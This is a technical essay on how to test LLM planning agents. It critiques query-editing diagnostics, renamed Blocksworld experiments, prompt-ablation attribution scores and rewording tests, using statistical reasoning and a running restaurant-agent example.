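Chen and colleagues report that the edits caused 11 to 58 times as much variation as reruns. That comparison is misleading because it uses individual results for the edits but average scores for the reruns. Their appendix gives the variation of individual results between reruns, which allows a fairer comparison. For Llama 3.1 8B, two runs of the same text disagreed about 0.1% of the time, and two differently edited versions disagreed about 2.7%. For Gemini 3.5 Flash the figures were 1.2% and 3.4%, and for Llama 3.3 70B both were about 1%. So trivial edits can change more results than reruns do, but not for every model, and most results stayed the same.

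These tasks involved a single response. Agents that work over many steps have more opportunities to diverge, even at temperature zero. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs in which the model Qwen3-32B had to fix the same bug. The first 93 tokens were identical. Then the model planned to search for a particular class in one run and to check the source code in the other. In the first run, it looked in only one file and put its patch in the wrong place. In the second, it searched a whole directory and fixed the bug.

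PDoctor's agents fall between these cases, making a handful of tool calls per query. Reruns did sometimes differ at temperature zero, where "Probability" accounted for 8% to 19% of the untimed failures. If we take the 19% for ReAct with GPT-3.5 as given, and assume that each edit only gives the agent another try, which fails at its overall rate of 62%, then with K = 2 the remaining shares would be 50%, 19%, 7% and 5%. The reported shares were 50%, 18%, 9% and 4%.

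This fits even better than the first calculation, with a much lower failure probability and a smaller K. It doesn't work for all the agents. For OpenAI Tools with GPT-3.5, the same assumptions predict a correct plan at 71% of the stages reached, but the actual rates were 44% to 54%. Still, the two calculations show that we can't infer from the label percentages how often the agent would have failed without the edits.

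### Adding a control group

The tester should run the original query as often as each edited version. They should try every kind of edit, even after one has worked, and complete all the planned runs instead of stopping at the first success. The failure that led the tester to choose the query should not count, because including a guaranteed failure would make the original query look worse than it is.

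Suppose a tester runs four versions of the waiter's query 100 times each and gets these results:

| Version | Failures | Effect (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | | |
| Other words | 88 | −2 | −11 to +7 |
| Another profession | 70 | −20 | −31 to −9 |
| New sentences | 85 | −5 | −14 to +4 |

The profession clearly matters here, but the other two effects could easily be zero. Suppose these percentages are the true failure probabilities and PDoctor dissects a failure on this query with K = 10. It would return "Terminal" 53% of the time, "Probability" 27% and "Topic" 20%. Ten attempts with other words will usually include a success, so PDoctor would seldom reach the edit that really helps.

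At temperature zero, repeated runs of the unchanged query may be nearly identical, so they are not a sufficient control. The tester should add a version with a trivial edit, such as different whitespace, and vary that edit between runs. If the agent succeeds more often with "precedes" than with the original query, but no more often than with the whitespace edits, there is no reason to think the original word was the problem. Alternatively, the tester can run the queries at the temperature the agent will use in practice.

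The control matters because retrying can solve many more tasks without any edit. Bjarnason and colleagues tested coding agents at temperature zero, and giving one of them five attempts instead of one raised the share of tasks it solved at least once by 24.9 percentage points. A tester who made five edits and counted the tasks that any of them solved could have attributed this gain to better wording.

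*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends reporting the result of every run and disregarding any difference smaller than the run-to-run spread. This is a good precaution with a few runs but too strict with many, because the uncertainty about the average shrinks as runs are added, while the spread of individual runs stays about the same. The confidence interval for the effect is a better guide to whether a difference is real.

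Some intervals will be too wide to support any conclusion, and PDoctor has no label for this. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes three verdicts for tests of agents: pass, fail and inconclusive. A dissection could use "inconclusive" whenever the interval includes both no effect and an effect large enough to matter. This would probably be common, since Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a change of 10 percentage points takes about 100 runs per scenario.

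Testing single queries this thoroughly takes many runs, but a tester who only wants to know which kinds of edit help an agent in general can spread the runs over many queries. For 100 failed queries, running the original again and three edited versions once each would take 400 runs. PDoctor with K = 10 could need up to 3,300 for the same queries if it made all ten attempts at every stage. The smaller experiment would compare changes to words, professions and sentences fairly, because each would get the same number of attempts on the same queries, but it would not explain any particular failure.

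Recording the kind of mistake in each run would help explain why an edit to the query changed the agent's planning. Sun and colleagues, who diagnose planning failures without editing the query, separate misunderstandings of the goal from logic errors and misuse of tools. If new wording mainly reduces misunderstandings, the original was probably unclear. If it mainly reduces failed tool calls, it would be worth checking whether the edit also changed the tool names.

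## Renaming a planning problem without changing its logic

Moving the waiter's query to a newsroom changes the tools and the usual order of work as well as the words. Researchers in automated planning test the effect of vocabulary more strictly. They take a problem whose text states all the rules and replace the names throughout without changing the rules.

### Blocksworld under three sets of names

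Blocksworld is a standard test problem for planning programs. Blocks stand on a table or on each other, and a robot hand has to rearrange them, holding one block at a time. It can pick up a block from the table, put it down, stack it on another block or unstack it. Researchers usually write such problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which splits the description into two files. The domain file lists the predicates (properties and relations, such as one block being on another) and the actions. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. The task file gives the objects, the starting state and the goal.

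Mystery Blocksworld replaces the names of the actions and predicates with unrelated English words, which are misleading because they already mean something else. A randomised version uses meaningless strings. This is what happens to the action of picking up block x (the strings in the last column are only examples):

| | Ordinary names | Misleading names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | pick-up x | attack x | k7qzt x |
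| Must be true before | clear x, ontable x, handempty | province x, planet x, harmony | b4xw x, rm2uq x, t8hvd |
| Becomes true | holding x | pain x | z5njc x |
| Becomes false | clear x, ontable x, handempty | province x, planet x, harmony | b4xw x, rm2uq x, t8hvd |

"Clear" means nothing is on top of the block. Someone who knows what picking up a block involves could guess most of the first column, but would have to work out the other two columns from the stated rules.

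Each name gets exactly one replacement, which appears everywhere the old name did. If the hand can pick up block a in some state, it can "attack" a in the renamed state, and the two resulting states differ only in names. The same holds at every later step, so renaming a plan changes neither its length nor whether it is valid. The oracle only needs to translate the names back. An agent that chose actions at random would do equally well on all three versions, so a lower score cannot be due to harder rules.

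Drew McDermott introduced renamed problems at the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the competing programs did not depend on a particular subject. The programs were classical planners, which search systematically through possible sequences of actions, so the three columns are the same problem to them.

### Early results with GPT-4

A group at Arizona State University that includes Subbarao Kambhampati began testing LLMs on Blocksworld in 2022. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 600 problems with three to five blocks, described in ordinary sentences. It solved this many:

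| Prompt | Ordinary names | Misleading names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No example | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| One solved example | 206 | 26 | 12 |
| One example with every step explained | 214 | 54 | not reported |

Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's successes probably came from matching patterns, since reasoning should still work when the names change. They also gave 50 people one problem each, with the ordinary names, and 39 solved theirs. We therefore don't know how much names like "attack" and "planet" would have hindered people.

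The format of the text also mattered. With the ordinary names and no example, GPT-4 solved 210 problems written in sentences but only 106 written in PDDL.

By 2024, the same group had found that reasoning models, which are trained to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, kept some of their success on Mystery Blocksworld, whereas ordinary LLMs had fallen to nearly zero. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) starts from this contrast.

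### Frontier models against classical planners

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, ran a much harder test. They generated 45 new tasks for each of eight domains from the 2023 planning competition, 360 in total. The domains included Blocksworld, elevator control, package delivery and Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes). The largest Blocksworld task had 477 blocks, compared with five in the 2023 study. They first posted their study in November 2025 and later added Gemini 3.1 Pro.

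Each LLM received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. It had no tools and one attempt per task, and a validation program checked its plan. The three classical planners were LAMA, which is a common baseline, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, which had each won a track of the 2023 competition. Each planner had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. For the obfuscated version, the researchers replaced all action, predicate and object names with random strings.

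| | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 | 0 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 | 0 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than any of the classical planners when the tasks used ordinary names, but three fewer than the best of them when random strings replaced the names. GPT-5 roughly matched LAMA with ordinary names but fell well behind it with random strings.

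The effect of renaming varied widely between domains, which the totals don't show. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 19 solved tasks to 3 in Blocksworld, but only from 33 to 28 in Childsnack, a domain about making and serving sandwiches. Some scores rose. Gemini 3 Pro solved 35 Blocksworld tasks with ordinary names and 39 with random strings, and Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 31 to 41 in Spanner, a domain about collecting spanners to tighten nuts.

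Each model attempted each version only once, so some of these changes may be run-to-run variation. Gemini 3.1 Pro's net loss of 14 tasks could plausibly be chance if about 50 or more of the 360 tasks flipped between success and failure. The scores for each domain imply at least 22 flips but don't show the total, so it's unclear whether the random strings made Gemini 3.1 Pro worse. GPT-5's loss of 53 tasks is far too large to explain this way.

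### Replacing some of the names

*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, October 2026) changes the vocabulary gradually to separate a problem's structural complexity from its semantic interpretability, meaning how easily a model can make sense of the names. It measures structural complexity by the length of the shortest plan.

A traditional planning heuristic estimates that length well without an LLM. For each unmet goal, it counts the stages needed to reach the goal if actions never undid anything, then adds the counts. Across three domains, its ranking of problems had an average correlation of 0.93 with the true ranking. Renaming cannot change this estimate, because the calculation doesn't use the meaning of the names.

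The researchers then gave the model Qwen 2.5-72B the same 40 Blocksworld problems five times, with an increasing share of the action and predicate names replaced by meaningless tokens:

| Names replaced | Problems solved | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% | 52–80% |
| 25% | 62.5% | 47–76% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 33–63% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 24–53% |
| 100% | 40.0% | 26–55% |

The model never declined to answer, but it wrote more malformed actions and more actions that the rules didn't allow at that point. Debnath and colleagues attribute the whole drop of 27.5 percentage points to interpretability. If we treat the first and last rows as independent samples, the 95% interval for the drop runs from about 6 to 49 points, so there was probably an effect, but its size is very uncertain.

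The result is weaker because the model could write at most 2,048 tokens, including its reasoning. Kharlapenko and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a smaller model from the same family, used an average of 353 tokens for ordinary Blocksworld and 1,479 for a renamed version. If Qwen2.5-72B also wrote more for renamed problems, some of its answers may have reached the limit before completing the plan, and the oracle would have counted them as failures.

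On separately generated sets of 40 problems, reported in the appendix, the same model solved 30% with ordinary names and 35% with uninformative ones. This comparison is less direct because the sets contain different problems, and Debnath and colleagues say they cannot explain the pattern. Still, a large effect of vocabulary should usually show up in a second sample. Two of the other models did worse on the renamed set, with Qwen2.5-14B falling from 40% to zero and Gemma2-9B from 40% to 27.5%.

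### Misleading names and missing help

Renaming an action with a misleading word such as "attack" removes the familiar name and also adds a conflicting one, so the model has to disregard the word's usual meaning. A random string such as "k7qzt" avoids this problem because it has no usual meaning. Not every drop in performance after renaming therefore measures how much of the planning depended on familiar words.

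Kharlapenko and colleagues wrote 14 sets of names to add to the original Mystery set and applied all 15 to the same 300 four-block puzzles. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, solved 96% of the puzzles with ordinary names. With the replacement names, it solved between 5% and 47%, depending on the set. It did worst when the names suggested operations that undo each other, such as planting and harvesting, or came from another coherent subject, such as legal proceedings. Largely unrelated words lowered its accuracy less.

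A score on Mystery Blocksworld depends partly on the particular words it uses. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) trains one language model to invent deceptive names for another to plan with. This can show how much a vocabulary can hurt planning, but not how much the ordinary names help.

Conflict is not always the main problem, though. With one solved example, GPT-4 did slightly better on the misleading names (26 problems) than on the random strings (12), so most of its loss must have had another cause. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) compared numbered placeholders such as "term1", ordinary nouns such as "chair", and random strings as replacement names in 35 formally described games. Three of the four models did well in most of the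 study's experiments, but they only had to apply a game's rules, for example to work out the next state or the legal moves, rather than find a plan that reaches a goal.

A tester can estimate how much ordinary names help the agent plan by comparing its results with those names to its results with random strings. Comparing random strings with misleading names then gives an estimate of how much the misleading meanings hurt. A test that uses only ordinary and misleading names can't separate these two effects.

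### Tokens and the length of the reasoning

Even replacing names with random strings changes more than their meaning. A common word such as "stack" may be a single token, while a random string usually takes several, which makes the text longer and gives the model more to copy correctly. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) concedes that this may account for part of the drop in its experiments. It also notes that choosing new names for every problem prevents a model from learning, over many problems, what each name stands for. One control would be to use several sets of short, neutral words as well as random strings and check that the drop is similar for all of them.

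The model's own output grows too. For the original Mystery names, Kharlapenko and colleagues report:

| Model | Solved, ordinary names | Tokens | Solved, Mystery names | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 556 | 18% | 3,837 |
| QwQ-32B | 96% | 3,633 | 35% | 16,186 |

Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to make a mistake, but length alone probably doesn't fully explain the drop. Suppose QwQ-32B makes fatal mistakes at a constant rate per token, and that this rate explains its 4% failure rate on ordinary problems. Reasoning about 4.5 times as long would then reduce its success rate to 83%, well above the observed 35%. Some of the extra length may also be a result of the model's difficulty with the problem, since a model that is stuck tends to keep writing.

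Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro also used many more reasoning tokens on obfuscated tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536. When it failed at that limit, it may have been able to solve the task with a larger budget. To the user, running out of tokens and planning badly both look like planning failures, but raising the limit would fix only the first.

Kharlapenko and colleagues also looked at QwQ-32B's activations, which a black-box tester cannot do. As the model reasoned, its activations for the same action under different names became more similar. Inserting these later activations near the start of a new run improved the model's accuracy. This suggests that the model gradually forms a representation of what the new names stand for and doesn't only match familiar words.

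### Problems the model has seen before

Blocksworld has been a public test for decades, so a model may have seen its problems and solutions in training. If it remembers some of the answers, renaming makes them harder to retrieve and lowers the score. In that case, the model would be relying on particular texts it has seen, not on the general meaning of words such as "stack".

Memorisation can also hide a drop in performance, because the renamed problems are public too. Kharlapenko and colleagues used 15 sets of names, including one of random strings, which were supposed to remove the help that meaningful names give. QwQ-32B still explicitly recognised the task as Blocksworld and translated the strings back, using about 2,000 tokens instead of the usual 15,000 to 20,000. The researchers infer that some version of Mystery Blocksworld was in its training data.

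*Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) replaced the names in 100 Blocksworld problems with nonsense. Performance fell sharply when the models wrote the plans themselves, which the researchers see as a sign of some memorisation. It did not fall much when the models only translated the description into PDDL and a classical planner did the search.

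Either memorisation or the loss of helpful words could explain the collapse. When translating, the models could evidently read the renamed descriptions well enough to restate the rules, so most of the failures probably arose during planning. But when Huang and colleagues added one sentence with a further constraint, translation success on the renamed problems fell by two thirds or more for all four models and both translation methods.

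Generating new problems is a better safeguard. Corrêa and colleagues did this for all their tasks, so the models could not have memorised those exact solutions, but they could still know the domains. In its visible reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently recognised four of the eight domains from their structure, despite the random strings used as names: Blocksworld, Sokoban, Transport and Floortile, in which robots paint a floor.

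The model solved seven fewer tasks in each group of domains, going from 104 to 97 in those it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the four it never identified. If recognition were responsible for its good results, it should have lost much more in the second group. The model might have recognised a domain without writing this down, but there is no sign in these figures that recognition helped it much.

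### Do newer models still need the names?

Valmeekam and colleagues argued in 2023 that reasoning should be robust to a change of names. By this criterion, some newer models reason about planning problems. GPT-4, when given no example, lost nearly all its successes after the names were changed. On much harder tasks, GPT-5 kept 74% of its successes and Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 94%. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that models still use the meaning of names but retain substantial ability without it.

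The improvement has been uneven. Gemini 2.5 Pro is older than GPT-5 but lost only 12% of its solved tasks, about the same as its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The developer's training methods may matter as much as the model's age. Huang and colleagues also got poor results with models from 2025 when the models wrote the plans themselves, so some recent models still have the problem.

Task difficulty also affects how large a loss appears. GPT-4.1 solved only 20 of the 360 tasks with ordinary names and none with obfuscated names. The zero does not by itself show that the model cannot plan without familiar words, because when a model can barely solve the original problems, almost any added difficulty can bring its score to zero. On the easier four-block puzzles, it solved about a fifth as many under misleading names as under ordinary ones. A tester should therefore choose tasks that the model solves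 fairly often, though not always, under ordinary names.

### From a set of problems to one user's request

All these experiments estimate an average effect over many problems. GPT-5's loss of 53 tasks out of 360 makes it likely that vocabulary affects its planning, but the restaurant's owner cannot learn from that why the agent opened the till at the wrong time on Friday.

The owner could adapt the method to the waiter's query by replacing all four task names with random strings, in both the sentences and the tool names. If the agent failed in 60 of 100 runs with the ordinary names and in 30 of 100 with the strings, something about the ordinary names was making it fail. They may have led the agent to follow the usual order of work. To find out which name was responsible, the owner would have to replace them one at a time, again with repeated runs. The strings wouldn't be a usable fix either,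 since no customer or waiter would write that way.

Most requests are also harder to rename than a PDDL file. We can rename a PDDL file without changing the task because it lists every precondition and effect, so the task can be solved without knowing what the names mean. A request like "Get the restaurant ready for dinner" doesn't list these rules. If we replaced "restaurant" and "dinner" with random strings, nobody could work out what to do, and we would learn nothing about the agent's planning from its failure.

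Users may also describe a goal in words that differ from the names of the developer's tools. *EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with goals such as having something "heated" when the available action was called "toast". A classical planner solved 44% of household tasks with such mismatches and none of the Blocksworld ones. Their system, in which an LLM matches the words and repairs the plan, solved 98% to 100%. An agent is useful here because it relies on the meaning of words, so a drop in performance after renaming is not necessarily a defect.

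The models in the obfuscation experiments wrote each plan all at once, whereas an agent gets a reply after each tool call and may be able to correct itself. Valmeekam and colleagues tested something similar by sending GPT-4 automatic reports of its errors, up to 15 times per problem. It eventually solved 41 of 50 ordinary Blocksworld problems that it had first failed, but only 5 of 50 with misleading names. Error messages may therefore help an agent least when the tool names are confusing. Developers can change those names, and a tool named with an opaque internal code is a realistic case for the test.

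## Blanking out parts of the prompt

A tester can remove part of the prompt, such as one sentence or all the rules, and measure how much the output depends on it. *Revealing the Barriers of Language Agents in Planning* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used this method on open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families to find out why agents plan badly.

Xie and colleagues call their method permutation feature importance. In that method, an analyst usually shuffles the values in one column of a data table and measures how much worse a model's predictions become. They instead replaced part of the prompt with an empty token and measured the change in the probability of the model's own plan. They did not measure whether the plan got better or worse, which limits what the scores can show about failures.

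### The attribution score

A language model writes a plan one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. The attribution score of prompt part i for plan token j is:

S(i, j) = P(y_j | X, Y_1:j−1) − P(y_j | X̂_i, Y_1:j−1)

- X is the full prompt.
- X̂_i is the same prompt with part i replaced by an empty token.
- y_j is token j of the plan.
- Y_1:j−1 is the plan up to that point, which is the same in both terms.
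- P is the probability that the model gives y_j after reading that text.

A positive score means that the part made the token more likely. Here is an invented example for the waiter's query, in which each task counts as one token and the blanked part is "Opening the till comes before taking orders":

| Plan so far | Next task | Probability, full prompt | Probability, sentence blanked | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
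| a | c (opening the till) | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| a, c, b | d (taking orders) | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

The sentence clearly influences the second task but has almost no influence on the last, because only one task is left by then. The agent had already met the requirement by opening the till, so the low score doesn't mean that the agent ignored the requirement.

Xie and colleagues score only the informative words of a plan, such as "Pick Up" or "red block". To compare models, they divide the scores by the largest absolute value and report them on a scale with a maximum of 100. A score of 25 is therefore a quarter of the largest score, not a drop of 25 percentage points in probability.

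### Blocks and holidays

The first of their two tasks was Blocksworld, the block-stacking problem. They divided its prompt into the definitions of the actions, the constraints (for example, that the hand must be empty before it picks up a block) and the question, which sets the goal. They computed scores for 200 randomly chosen problems.

The second was *TravelPlanner* (2024), a benchmark that several of the same researchers had introduced. Its 1,225 queries are requests for trips, such as three days in Rockford for one person with a budget of $1,700. A plan must specify transport, meals, attractions and accommodation for each day. It passes only if it meets every requirement in the query and unstated commonsense ones, such as not visiting the same restaurant twice. In the two-stage version, an agent first searches a database of nearly four million records. Xie and colleagues used the sole-planning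 version, in which the prompt already contains the necessary information, so their results concern writing a plan without tools.

"Constraint" means something different in their TravelPlanner scores. The user's budget is part of the question, so they instead blanked attributes of the items the model had chosen, such as a hotel's price. A low score suggests that the price had little influence on the choice of that hotel, but it does not measure the influence of the sentence about the budget.

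### Weak rules and a fading question

All the constraint scores were below 25, and Xie and colleagues conclude that agents do not refer to constraints adequately when they plan. They also looked at individual rules for Llama 3.1 70B. The rule for picking up a block, for example, should matter most when the model writes "Pick Up", but they found only weak links between rules and their matching actions. On TravelPlanner, cuisine type was the only attribute with much influence.

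Repeating the rules made some of them more influential. The rule for unstacking a block scored 0.02 (on a scale from −1 to 1) in the original prompt, but the corresponding entry in an added list of reminders scored 0.20. More influence is not always better, because a reminder can be wrong. One of the human-written reminders allows unstacking only if the block is "clear and on the table", but a block that needs unstacking is on top of another block.

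On both benchmarks, the question's score and the success rate fell as the plan grew longer. Xie and colleagues infer that the agents lose track of the goal. This is plausible, but the formula could produce a similar decline in an agent that never loses track. The formula calculates every score given the earlier steps, which already contain information about the goal. The further the plan has progressed, the easier it may be to guess the next step without the question, as with the waiter's last task.

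That is probably not the whole explanation. After Xie and colleagues trained two of the smaller models on solved Blocksworld problems, the question's score rose between the second and fourth steps before it fell. A better test would use pairs of goals whose plans share the first four steps but differ at the fifth. If the agent is no longer using the goal, it will often choose the same fifth step for both.

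### Leaving out the rules and counting solutions

Xie and colleagues also removed the constraint descriptions from the Blocksworld prompt and counted how many problems the models still solved. This test needs no token probabilities. The counts below assume that they used all 500 problems in their validation set, which fits the reported percentages:

| Model | Solved with constraints | Solved without constraints |
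|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 12 (2.4%) | 18 (3.6%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 (0.6%) | 3 (0.6%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 194 (38.8%) | 49 (9.8%) |
| Qwen2 7B, trained on Blocksworld | 227 (45.4%) | 227 (45.4%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on Blocksworld | 242 (48.4%) | 229 (45.8%) |

With the constraints blanked out, Llama 3.1 70B's success rate fell by 29 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 24 to 34 if we treat the two sets of results as independent. The trained models' success rates fell little or not at all, probably because these models had learned the rules from the solved examples.

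Llama 3.1 70B lost three quarters of its solutions without the constraints, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that constraints play only a minor role. Perhaps most steps in a plan are easy to predict and only a few depend on the constraints. The average score would then be low, even though getting one of those few steps wrong would ruin the plan.

Qwen2 7B solved six more problems (1.2 percentage points) without the constraints. Xie and colleagues take this as a sign that constraints can distract weaker agents. But the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.9 to +3.3 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

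Both prompts were tested on the same problems, so a paired comparison could be more sensitive. If Qwen2 7B solved the original 12 again plus six new ones, an exact test gives a p-value of 0.03 (a difference at least this large would occur 3% of the time by chance). If it lost one of the original 12 and gained seven new ones, the p-value would be 0.07. If the 12 and the 18 were entirely different problems, it would be 0.36. Xie and colleagues don't report which problems the model solved or how much its results varied between runs. The low success rates suggest that Qwen2 7B could hardly solve Blocksworld with either prompt.

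### Explaining a plan and explaining its failure

An attribution score measures how much part of the prompt contributed to the plan that the agent produced. A tester who wants to explain a failure has to know whether that part made failure more likely, and the answer can be the opposite. Suppose the agent answers the waiter's query with cabd, which is wrong because it opens the till before setting the tables. These invented figures show what might happen when the tester blanks the sentence "Opening the till comes before taking orders" but the oracle still enforces it:

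| | Full query | Sentence blanked |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of cabd | 30% | 5% |
| Probability of all other wrong orders | 30% | 80% |
| Failure probability | 60% | 85% |

The sentence made cabd much more likely, perhaps because it starts with the till. An attribution method would correctly identify the sentence as an important reason for that plan. But removing it would make the agent fail more often, because other wrong orders would replace cabd.

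Xie and colleagues' interpretation of negative scores has the same problem. They concluded that the constraints were harming Qwen2 7B's planning because the constraints had a negative score. A negative score means that the constraints made the model's plans less likely, but about 98% of those plans were wrong, so making them less likely might be an improvement. To find out, we would need the probability of a correct plan with and without the constraints, which the count of solved problems estimates.

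### A prompt with a hole in it

Counting failures doesn't show whether a deleted requirement was badly worded, because deleting it also changes the task. Suppose the tester removes the waiter's sentence about the till and taking orders. If the oracle still enforces that requirement, it will penalise the agent for breaking a rule it never received. If the oracle drops the requirement, it will accept eight of the 24 possible orderings instead of three, so an agent that guesses will succeed 33% of the time instead of 12.5%.

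A prompt with a missing part is also unlike anything a user would send, and the model may respond to the gap itself. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) includes a useful example, a puzzle about how long some workers need to finish a job. Each test removed one part of the prompt and sampled five answers:

| Part removed | Sampled answers | Share that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the job and the workers' speeds | 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 20% |
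| Instruction to convert the units | 60, 60, 60, 60, 30 | 100% |
| Instruction to give a smaller number than the correct one | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0% |

Without the job's size and the speeds, the model couldn't calculate an answer, so it guessed small numbers. Its guesses usually matched its original answer of 1. By this measure, the numbers in the puzzle hardly mattered, even though the puzzle can't be solved without them.

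The measured effect of one part of a prompt can also depend on which other parts are missing. A revised version of *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024) tested how the model Muse Glimmer chose between two flights, A and B. Removing flight B's price from the complete prompt showed that the price had pushed the model clearly towards A. When the effect was averaged over many prompts with different words masked, the same price pushed the model very slightly towards B. In one analysis, the most influential part of the prompt was just the "B." at the end of the instruction.

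### Doing without token probabilities

The attribution score needs more than black-box access, because the tester has to make the model continue from a chosen partial plan and read the probability of a chosen token. Xie and colleagues could not do this through OpenAI's interface, so they computed scores only for open-weight Llama and Qwen models. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes a newer score that also needs next-token probabilities.

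Other methods compare sampled outputs. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, use a function that turns each output into a number, for example its similarity to the original answer. The simplest version removes one part at a time:

score of part s = S(original output) − S(output without part s)

One method scores whole sentences first and then divides only the important ones into phrases or words, which saves model runs on long texts. It was tested on summaries and question answering with older, mostly small models. Scores based on text similarity ranked the parts differently from scores based on token probabilities, and 88 machine learning practitioners judged one of the similarity measures more faithful. Their judgment is weak evidence, because they could not see what had influenced the model.

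Removing one part at a time can miss parts that matter only in combination. *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) therefore also removes random groups of words. A word's score is the new responses' average similarity to the original response when the word is present, minus the average when it is absent. This approximates the word's Shapley value, which is its average contribution across combinations of the other words. In one test, random words inserted into prompts scored 0.033 lower on average than the original words. But scores assigned at random also gave a gap of 0.017, when it should have been about zero, so the 0.033 gap is weaker evidence for the method than it looks.

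*AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) applied the idea to agents by removing tools instead of words. Scoring eight tools took about 130 runs. When irrelevant tools were present, the expected tool had the highest score for six of seven prompts, but these were simple requests such as a calculation or a stock price. The method does not account for the order of tool calls. The waiter needs all four tools whatever the order, so their scores would not explain why the agent opened the till too early.

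Similarity to the original response is a poor measure for studying failures. If the original plan was wrong, a part of the prompt scores high if it makes the agent repeat the error. The tester can also mistake run-to-run variation for the effect of an edit. Using token probabilities avoids this problem.

The tester can fix the first problem by using the oracle instead of a similarity measure. If S is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, its average over many runs estimates the failure probability. The score is then the failure probability of the original query minus that of the edited one. *Prompt Valuation Based on Shapley Values* (2023) measures success similarly, by the share of correct answers a model gives with different combinations of prompts. Testing the waiter's three sentences would take 400 runs, with 100 for the original query and 100 for each of the three shortened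 versions.

For agents, the tester can also replay a single decision. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) keeps all the steps before a decision fixed, edits the model's input at that point and compares samples from the two versions. The restaurant's owner could start from the log of Friday's run, remove one sentence just before the agent opened the till, and count how often it still made that call. This estimates the same difference in probability as Xie and colleagues' formula without needing token probabilities, but it requires an interface that lets the tester supply the earlier steps. To explain the failure as well, the owner would have to run each replay to the end and check the resulting plan.

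Some methods avoid rerunning the agent. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, used small open-weight models to analyse records of agents running on GPT-4.1. Given a question such as which policy led to a cancellation, their full system found the right earlier step 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the best frontier model they tested. They point out that this method traces an action through the visible record but does not establish its cause inside the acting model. It also can't show what the agent would have done with a different query. Asking the agent to explain itself would take even less computation, but according to *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026), such explanations justify an output without isolating the inputs that influenced it.

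### TravelPlanner since 2024

The models Xie and colleagues tested are now old, and the TravelPlanner scores from that time are out of date. *TravelPlanner* reported a success rate of 0.6% for GPT-4. In Xie and colleagues' tests later that year, GPT-4o passed 7.8% of the 180 validation queries and OpenAI's o1 passed 15.6%, the best result without extra training or reminders.

Newer systems pass most of the validation queries. *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* (2026) reports pass rates of 94.4% in the sole-planning version and 91.7% in the two-stage version, using models no newer than DeepSeek-V3. In the same comparison, prompting a model directly solved 0.6%, or one query. *TriFlow* (2025) reached 91.1% with GPT-4o. On the 1,000 test queries, *HiMAP-Travel* (2026) reached 52.7% with a model of only 8 billion parameters.

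These gains come largely from the software around the model. Behavior Forest, for example, plans transport, accommodation, meals and attractions separately, checks whether the parts fit together, and returns any violations for another attempt. TriFlow allows up to eight rounds of corrections. GPT-4o's low score in 2024 therefore means that it rarely met the constraints in a single attempt, not that it was incapable of meeting them. The attribution scores also describe only single attempts. There appears to be no published TravelPlanner score for a 2026 frontier model prompted directly, so we don't know how much of this weakness remains.

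## Rewording a request while keeping its meaning

Rewording a query, unlike deleting a sentence from it, leaves the task unchanged as long as the new version asks for the same thing. PDoctor reworded queries by swapping keywords within a fixed grammar. In more recent experiments, language models rewrite the whole request. The text is more natural, but the tester can no longer be certain that the meaning is the same.

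### Five edits in two classes

In *AgentDiff*, Zhang and Guo (2026) used five edits to find which kind of rewording most often changes an agent's answer. They posted the study in May 2026 and have since revised it.

| Edit | Class | How they made it |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | meaning-bearing | A language model rewrote the whole question |
| Synonyms | meaning-bearing | A language model replaced two or three common verbs or adjectives |
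| Reordering | presentation | A program rearranged the statements but left the question itself in place |
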